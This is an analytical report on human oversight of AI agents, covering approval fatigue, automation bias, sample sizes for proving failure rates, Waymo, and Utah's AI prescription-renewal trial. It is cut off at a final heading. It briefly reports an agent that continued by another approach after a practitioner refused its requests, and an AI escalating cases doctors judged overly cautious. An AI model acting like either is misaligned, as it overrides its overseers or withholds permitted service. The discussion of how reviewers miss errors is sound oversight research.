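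The researchers later designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. The result is tentative because there were so few participants, but it suggests that organisations should not judge a review screen by how much staff like it.

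### How long an approval lasts and what silence means

An approval should cover the exact action the reviewer saw. In the system Hossain and colleagues designed, the software checks the action again if any detail changes after the review. Many coding tools let a user approve a kind of action for a whole session or longer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that these "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. If a hardship officer could click "always allow" on refusals, one click would move the agent from L4 to L5 for that task. Whoever sets the permitted autonomy level should make that decision.

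Some agents ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This saves time, but the approval should lapse if the agent departs from the plan. A denial also needs a clear scope: to be effective, it has to rule out the result, however the agent might reach it. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach.

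If nobody answers a request, the action should not go ahead, because that would treat silence as approval. But leaving a request unanswered is also harmful when the law gives the lender 21 days to reply, so after a set time the request should pass to a second officer and then to a manager. Blocking the action by default may need to change in services where waiting puts people in danger.

### How people supervise agents in practice

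People who face too many approval prompts look for ways to avoid them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

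Anthropic found a similar shift among users of Claude Code, which by default asks before each action. New users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action.

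This may well be true of programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but a hardship officer has no such test for a refusal. The data also cannot show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer mandatory approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests instead that people keep approving because they are tired and under pressure to deliver. On Anthropic's wider platform, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

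### What happens when the AI is wrong

Approval fatigue explains why reviewers stop checking, but automation bias affects those who still check. Researchers can measure this bias by deliberately giving reviewers wrong advice.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI each diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received the original advice. The training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so training alone is not enough of a safeguard.

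How well reviewers correct an error also depends on whether the original decision was too harsh or too generous. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and the teachers could see which answers were correct. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI had given it left a 22% larger error than those who believed a colleague had. When it was too generous, the two groups did not differ significantly. If hardship officers behave the same way, they will be worst at correcting wrongful refusals, which hurt borrowers most.

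In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that used both. The researchers told the second group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but both groups followed the recommendations equally often. In later interviews, participants described putting their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

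Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before they saw an AI system's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

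*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography study with a far worse result. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. They had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which probably led them to trust the system. The tasks in the two studies are too different for a direct comparison, but the tumour-cell study suggests that having officers record their own view before they see the agent's would be an easy precaution.

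### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Some critics argue that requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

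Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that is built to absorb a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was still open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who took the light to mean it was closed. An officer who relies on an agent's inaccurate summary to approve a refusal is in a similar position.

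The experiments only partly support Green's first claim. Reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the worst of Hossain and colleagues' screens and 76% with the best, so oversight reduced harm but still let many unsafe requests through. His second claim is harder to test, but an organisation can ask whether it would still run the agent at this level if reviewers caught only half of its errors. If not, it is relying on an ability its reviewers may not have. It should then measure how many errors they catch before it lets the agent act, and should not punish an officer for missing an error that most colleagues would also have missed.

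### Ways to catch more errors

The simplest improvement is to ask for fewer approvals and choose them better. If only 60 of the lender's 400 daily requests are refusals, one officer can spend six minutes on each refusal and finish in a working day. Other officers can check a sample of the rest afterwards. Software that estimates the risk of each action can do some of the choosing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes this as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but as of May 2026 it had found no commercial product using the approach.

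Giving officers fewer approvals does not ensure that they read them carefully. The lender can test this by taking old cases with known answers, changing the agent's recommendation to a wrong one and mixing them into the day's work, while software prevents any letters from going out. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. The share of planted errors that officers catch shows how well they review, which a low rate of changed decisions cannot show.

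In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If the lender's agent recommended 15,000 refusals a year and 3% of them were wrong, officers who caught 44% of the errors would still send out about 250 wrongful refusals. A catch rate measured with planted errors is reliable only if those errors are as subtle as the agent's real ones.

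A second reviewer should help, but usually by less than you would expect from two independent checks. If two officers each caught 44% of errors independently, together they would catch 69%. But some errors are hard for almost everyone, so the officers will tend to miss the same ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 68% of 203 scientific reviewers failed to notice that a paper's results did not support its conclusions. The second officer must also decide without seeing the first one's answer, or the lender will get much the same opinion twice. The paper also cites a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

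AI can still help a human reviewer, especially by finding the relevant evidence. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement in a debt case and highlights the passages that support its conclusion. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6% more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. The gains were largest where the students would otherwise have searched through long documents.

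AI can also warn the reviewer about a particular recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT that was deliberately wrong in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. A lender that does this should use a different model from the one that runs its agent, since two copies of the same model could misread a payslip in the same way.

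## How much evidence justifies a higher level of autonomy

Before raising an agent's autonomy level, an organisation has to estimate how often the agent would harm someone if nobody checked its work first. Many trials instead measure how often a reviewer agrees with the agent, which is easier. In Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, for example, the thresholds the Utah Department of Commerce describes for one company are rates of agreement with physicians.

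### Measuring harm instead of agreement

An agreement rate gives a disagreement over the wording of a letter the same weight as a wrongful refusal. It also counts a case as a success when the officer and the agent make the same mistake. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical AI, measures how often a system's errors could harm a patient, how badly and in what way.

An AI can agree with human reviewers and still be wrong, because the reviewers may be wrong most of the time. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* examines 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, researchers scored the AI against a person's reading of the same image. In tests on jaws from human cadavers, where researchers could check the tissue itself, people reading ordinary X-rays detected only 16% to 38% of the lesions, although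 a study in dogs found a rate of 77%. If scored against the readers in the cadaver tests, an AI that always agreed with them would have received 100% while missing most of the disease.

Two reviewers can also agree on most labels without agreeing on any errors. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, two reviewers gave the same correctness label to 95.5% of 200 actions, but one marked eight actions incorrect and the other marked none. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17. Even one reviewer can be inconsistent. A physician in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) labelled 5.8% of responses unsafe in one set and 87.8% in another, and the researchers discarded the second set of labels as unreliable.

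Agreement rates are inflated further when people defer to the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. In a trial that recorded only final answers, the 15 correct answers that physicians abandoned would probably have counted as evidence in the AI's favour.

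Agreement rates also depend on how much effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. A lender whose officers can approve an AI's recommendations with one click but must write a paragraph to reject them should expect the agreement rate to overstate the AI's accuracy.

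A better trial defines what counts as a failure, and how severe each failure is, before the trial starts. For the lender, a failure might be refusing relief to a borrower who qualified for it. Officers would decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers, and a second officer would recheck the cases where the first officer and the agent disagreed, along with some where they agreed. The lender should also track later outcomes, such as refusals that the complaints authority overturned.

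AI models can score far more cases than people can, but someone has to compare their scores with human scores. An AI judge in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) rated 50% of clinical decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference standard. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

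### The rule of three

Suppose the lender has defined failure well and its agent has handled n cases without one. The agent's true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n.

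This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended to surgeons who had seen more than 30 cases without a particular complication. By this rule, an agent with 300 clean cases could still fail 1% of the time. Supporting a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. At 400 requests a day, the lender would need 75 working days to collect them. If only refusals count, and there are 60 a day, it would need 500 working days, or about two years.

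A single failure raises the bound considerably. The bound is now the failure rate p at which n cases would have a 5% chance of producing at most one failure. For small p, that chance is about (1 + np) × e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 4.74, so the bound is about 4.74/n. With one failure in 30,000 cases, the lender could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
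|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the exact formula to a common rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean cases cannot exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%, so the agent could be perfect or could get a quarter of its cases wrong. The chance that the eleventh action fails is a different figure, which would be 1 in 12, or about 8%, if every failure rate had seemed equally likely beforehand.

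Some statisticians think the rule ignores too much information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions, and that it is better to combine the record with what they already know. For example, if separate software blocks any refusal without a completed income check, the lender has good reason to expect fewer failures than the count alone suggests. Using prior knowledge this way is reasonable, but the people who supply it will often want the agent promoted, so a reviewer should ask to see the result both with and without it.

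### What a sample misses

Once an agent acts without prior approval, officers may check only a sample of its work. If the agent fails in 0.5% of cases and officers review a random 10%, the chance that a case is both a failure and reviewed is 0.005 × 0.10, or 1 in 2,000, so officers review their first failure after 2,000 cases on average. By then the agent has failed about ten times, and about nine of those failures have gone unreviewed.

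There is a 5% chance that the lender will process 6,000 cases, including about 30 failures, before officers review a failure. The calculation also assumes that officers recognise every failure they review. If they recognised only 44%, as the education experts did in *EduPanel*, they would catch the first one after an average of about 4,500 cases and 23 failures.

A low failure rate can also add up to many failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate will fail five times on average in 1,000 unattended actions, and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. It therefore makes sense to start from the number of failures the organisation could tolerate in a quarter and work back to an acceptable failure rate.

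### What driverless cars needed

The best-known version of this problem concerns cars. In *Driving to safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were safe. The death rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three again, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

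Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, of driving to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Testing the rate of more common events takes less driving, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before the cars went on sale. They called for simulation, pilot schemes and regulations that would change as evidence arrived.

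Waymo now has a record on that scale, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Such a large difference can be detected in far fewer miles than a 20% improvement. But Waymo still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower.

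Independent researchers found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026) studied about 50 million earlier driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The figure is based on 64 crashes, and the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which incidents a person would have reported. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the cars had avoided freeways and often drove without any occupants who could be injured. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag inflated, a measure that doesn't depend on having passengers, fell by 82%.

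Most of this evidence exists only because regulators, who had other grounds for confidence, let the cars into service before anyone could prove how safe they were. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's calculation points out that nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Even with that confidence, strong claims remain hard to prove. An organisation whose only evidence for its AI agent is a clean record is in a weaker position.

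### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but an agent's results under supervision may differ from its results when unsupervised. If officers reject the agent's worst proposals before they take effect, the remaining cases will make it look more reliable than it is. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that such a record is evidence about the reviewer and does not show how often the agent would fail without one. A low correction rate can also mislead, because it may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, as *The Digital Apprentice* warns.

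Shadow running avoids much of this problem. The agent receives live cases and records what it would do, but people decide the cases without seeing its answers. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) begins a gradual increase in trust with a shadow mode, in which the agent proposes and a person decides. For useful evidence, the lender must score every proposal, including those an officer would have stopped. It should also score whole cases, because an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 independent steps correctly only 36% of the time. Shadow running cannot show how borrowers would respond to the agent's own letters, so a small live trial of reversible actions should follow.

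Early cases are often easy ones. An agent with 10,000 clean cases might have handled only 200 refusals, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate for refusals. The lender can address this with a stratified sample, counting each type of case separately and deliberately including enough of the difficult ones. But testing more categories creates more chances of error. If an organisation tested 100 tasks separately at 95% confidence, and the agent's failure rate was right at the limit on all of them, the organisation should expect to promote the agent on about five by mistake. It can reduce this risk by requiring a higher level of confidence for each task.

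Severe failures may be too rare to appear in any practical sample of ordinary cases, so testers have to target them directly. Suppose one hardship notice in 1,000 mentions violence at home. If the agent handles 300 realistic test notices of this kind without a failure, its failure rate on them is probably below 1%. That would mean fewer than 1 failure of this kind per 100,000 notices overall. Showing the same thing with ordinary cases would have taken 300,000 of them. The result depends on knowing how common such notices are and on writing realistic ones. Waymo did something similar by reconstructing fatal crashes in simulation. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

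Thirty thousand cases may also amount to far fewer independent tests. A model that misreads one employer's payslips will probably misread all of them. Running more copies of the agent produces cases faster, but the copies will probably make the same mistakes. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of similar cases in a group and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, 30,000 cases count as about 5,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 to about 6 in 10,000. The lender can spread its sample across many employers, document formats and months, and limit how many cases the agent decides before officers have checked some.

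A failure rate measured on ordinary cases does not apply to an attacker, who can search for one input that works and use it repeatedly. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted false information into medical cases. Clinicians reviewed 89 of the results and found that in 34 the model had relied on the falsehood, answered wrongly and risked serious harm. A system can have this kind of weakness even if no serious incidents have been recorded. News From The States reported that Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents from its prescription trial, but that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities. Organisations need adversarial testing before they give an agent more autonomy, along with limits on the damage that one successful attack could do.

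An organisation that keeps checking the results until they look good will promote too many agents. Suppose the lender requires 30,000 clean cases but, after one failure, extends the trial to 47,400 cases and passes the agent if there are no more failures. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing either test alone, but about a 7.6% chance when the lender uses both in this way. A further extension to 63,000 cases, with two failures allowed, raises the chance to about 9.4%.

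Taneja and Weber's own promotion rule has this flaw in a more serious form. It resets the count to zero after each rejection and lets the agent try again indefinitely. For a tolerable failure rate of 5%, it requires 59 clean approvals in a row. They calculate that an agent failing at exactly that rate would need 392 approvals on average to be promoted, and treat this as the rule's drawback. But because the agent can keep trying, it is certain to be promoted eventually. Even an agent that failed 10% of the time would be promoted after about 5,000 approvals on average.

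The remedy is a stopping rule that fixes the number of cases, the permitted failures and the dates of any interim checks before the trial begins. If the agent fails, the lender should change something before trying again and keep the earlier failures on record. Waymo does part of this. It publishes its benchmarks in advance and makes a comparison only after calculating that it may have enough miles. The rule depends on the agent staying the same throughout the trial, but a model update may change it.

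### Which benchmark the agent must meet

People disagree about what to compare an agent with, so even an accurate failure rate doesn't settle whether it is good enough. Waymo mainly compares its cars with the average human driver, and that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who runs the US association of state highway safety offices, defends this kind of comparison in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

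A higher benchmark would be a sober driver who is watching the road. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in some of its safety tests, but it cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. Insurance claims allow a different comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

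The right benchmark depends partly on who bears the risk. Pedestrians cannot choose who is driving, so it is fair to compare a self-driving car with the average driver. A careful driver who hands over control to the car needs to know whether it drives better than a careful driver. Borrowers are more like pedestrians because they cannot choose which loan officer handles their case, but they are entitled to expect a competent one.

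In Utah, the opposing sides in the dispute over prescription renewals used different benchmarks. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial's suspension and argued that refills require a physician's authorisation because patients who go without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the system with how US clinicians routinely decide renewals, often with incomplete information. In the state's announcement of the trial, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the company's co-founder stressed the harm from patients not taking their medication, which treats no renewal at all as the alternative.

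Comparison with no service is the easiest benchmark to meet and the easiest to abuse. It is fair when people would otherwise go without and no human service could reach them in time. The Australian lender could not fairly use it, because the lender has a legal duty to answer every hardship notice whether or not it has an agent. Requiring the agent to beat the best professional can be too strict, because it could keep a human service that is worse than the agent running for years. That requirement may still be justified where an error would be irreversible and the best professionals are available.

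The benchmark also determines how much evidence the organisation needs. Suppose the lender's officers make errors in 4% of cases, and it wants to show that the agent's error rate is at most one percentage point higher. If the two error rates are actually equal, the lender would need about 4,750 cases from the officers and the same number from the agent to have an 80% chance of showing this. Proving a small improvement takes much more evidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a 5% lower death rate than human drivers would need to be driven 215 billion miles to demonstrate the difference.

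A good average can also hide poor service to one group, such as borrowers who write in poor English. The lender could require the agent to do at least as well as its officers for each large group of borrowers, with both measured in the same way. It could also set an absolute limit on wrongful refusals that might lead to someone losing their home. If the lender cannot gather enough evidence that the agent stays within that limit, an officer should still have to approve any refusal that might have that result.

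## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from Doctronic, a New York company, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in such decisions. At first, a doctor approves every renewal. If the system performs well, the state can let it send renewals straight to pharmacies and have doctors check them afterwards. This would move the system from L4 to L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

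### The rules Utah set aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to suspend state rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI products, if the agency that enforces those rules consents. For Doctronic's trial, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors. In October 2025, both agencies and Doctronic signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which lasts twelve months. The trial started in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

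As long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement, the Division will not enforce:

- the ban on practising without a licence, when the AI authorises a renewal
- several telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients
- the rules on unprofessional conduct, against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber.

Other state laws, including privacy law, still apply, and harmed patients can still sue. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

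Utah cannot waive federal law, which also restricts who may prescribe, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the reporter for ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

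The system therefore reached patients with much less evidence than IDx-DR, the eye-screening device that the FDA authorised after a trial at ten clinics. Doctronic's proposal relied mainly on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth appointments, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study provides little evidence on whether the AI can detect when a long-term medicine has stopped being suitable.

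### What the AI may renew

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines. It then asks the patient whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue tests. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

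The agreement lists 192 eligible medicines, from vitamins and antidepressants to blood thinners. The list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers, although Axios reported that painkillers were excluded. The trial excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the Office's memorandum of May 2026, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The Office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

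The AI must pass a case to a doctor if:

- Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the patient's information conflicts, or the case is too complex for the guidelines
- the patient may be having a complication from the medicine
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

If the AI cannot confirm who the patient is or read the label, it declines the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support.

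### The three phases

| Phase | Cases | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Originally the first 250 patients; now the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the AI has acted |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, after the AI has acted |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

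The signed agreement applies the threshold of 250 to the whole trial, whereas *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, applies it to each class of drug. The two differ because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the rule. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, and only with the Office's approval.

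Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and Dinsmore both report that doctors will check about 10% of cases once phase one ends. Under the agreement, doctors must first review all of the next 1,000 patients' cases, and such sampling starts only in phase three. The Office's list of amendments includes no change to this requirement. It is less clear whether each group of medicines now needs its own 1,000 patients.

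The amendment improves on the original rule, under which 250 patients spread across 192 medicines would have averaged 1.3 patients per medicine. If the new groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, phase one will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions, or about 12 per medicine. But a group can still combine medicines with very different risks. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner, so a good record with aspirin could help apixaban advance. The threshold also now counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who renews three medicines counts three times, even though one mistake about that person's health could affect all three.

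A more serious weakness is that the agreement sets no minimum for any of the figures Doctronic must measure, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often doctors agree with it. The Office can therefore decide whether the results are good enough after it has seen them.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the Office published results from the first five months, all from phase one. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing.

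| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests for which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Recommended renewals that the first doctor accepted | 91% |
| Recommended renewals that a first or second doctor accepted | 97% |
| Requests that the AI sent to a doctor instead | 28% |
| Those escalations that the doctor judged overly cautious | 31% |

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but does not give the number of cases, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If there had been 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. The first doctor would have questioned about 16 of them, and neither doctor would have accepted about 5. With so few cases, the true share of renewals that neither doctor would accept could be almost 6%.

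The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favour. A second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the acceptance rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have given the second doctor some renewals that the first had accepted. The Office reports in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. To show this reliably, two doctors would have to judge the same randomly chosen cases separately.

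The doctors also based their decisions on the information the AI had collected. When they asked for more, they often wanted something like a recent laboratory result. But if the AI had not asked about a new medicine, or the patient had forgotten to mention one, the doctor might have had no reason to suspect a problem. Reviewers' tendency to defer to AI would raise the agreement rate further.

Doctronic rated how much harm each disagreement between the AI and the doctor could have caused. About three months into the trial, none of the cases it had reported was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These ratings are more useful than an agreement rate, but they leave out any case in which the AI and the doctor made the same mistake.

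The overly cautious escalations were about 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of them. But the Office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Tuning would spare some patients a wait, but the earlier results would be weaker evidence about the tuned system because they came from a more cautious one.

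### What a clean record would show

Even if the AI made no serious errors with the 250 patients in the original phase one, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 240 of the next 20,000 patients would receive a seriously wrong renewal. If the AI also made no serious errors in phase two, bringing the total to 1,250 patients, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 48 patients in 20,000.

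Both limits depend on someone recognising every serious error. This is doubtful for long-term medicines, because a drug can damage a patient's kidneys for months before a blood test reveals it. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but a patient who is hospitalised may never tell the company. Three months without a reported incident is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Phase three would make errors harder to find. If 0.24% of renewals contained a serious error and doctors reviewed a random 10%, they would come across the first error after about 4,200 renewals on average. The AI would have made about ten serious errors by then. If doctors reviewed only 5%, it would have made about twenty before they came across one.

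### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension. Besides its medical objections, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Office and the Division pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals.

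This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger. It is less reassuring about the board's main worry, which was the AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor, because it relies on benchmarks for which the agreement sets no values. The Office and the board have since formed a joint working group, which seems better than consulting the board after launch.

Others shared the board's concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension. It warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly could approve the AI's decisions without properly checking them, and it wanted regulators to require records of when doctors overrule the AI. It also objected that the published evidence for such systems came largely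 from simulations and company studies in different settings. This fairly describes the study in Doctronic's proposal.

Public Citizen's letter also cites an article by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argue that monitoring a treatment, adjusting its dose and reassessing the patient are core medical work and suit licensed professionals better than software. The agreement already prevents the AI from adjusting doses. Reassessment is harder, because the AI has to detect when a dose that was right last year is wrong now. It can ask good questions, but it cannot examine the patient and may not have the test results that would show the dose is wrong.

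### Who answers for a mistake

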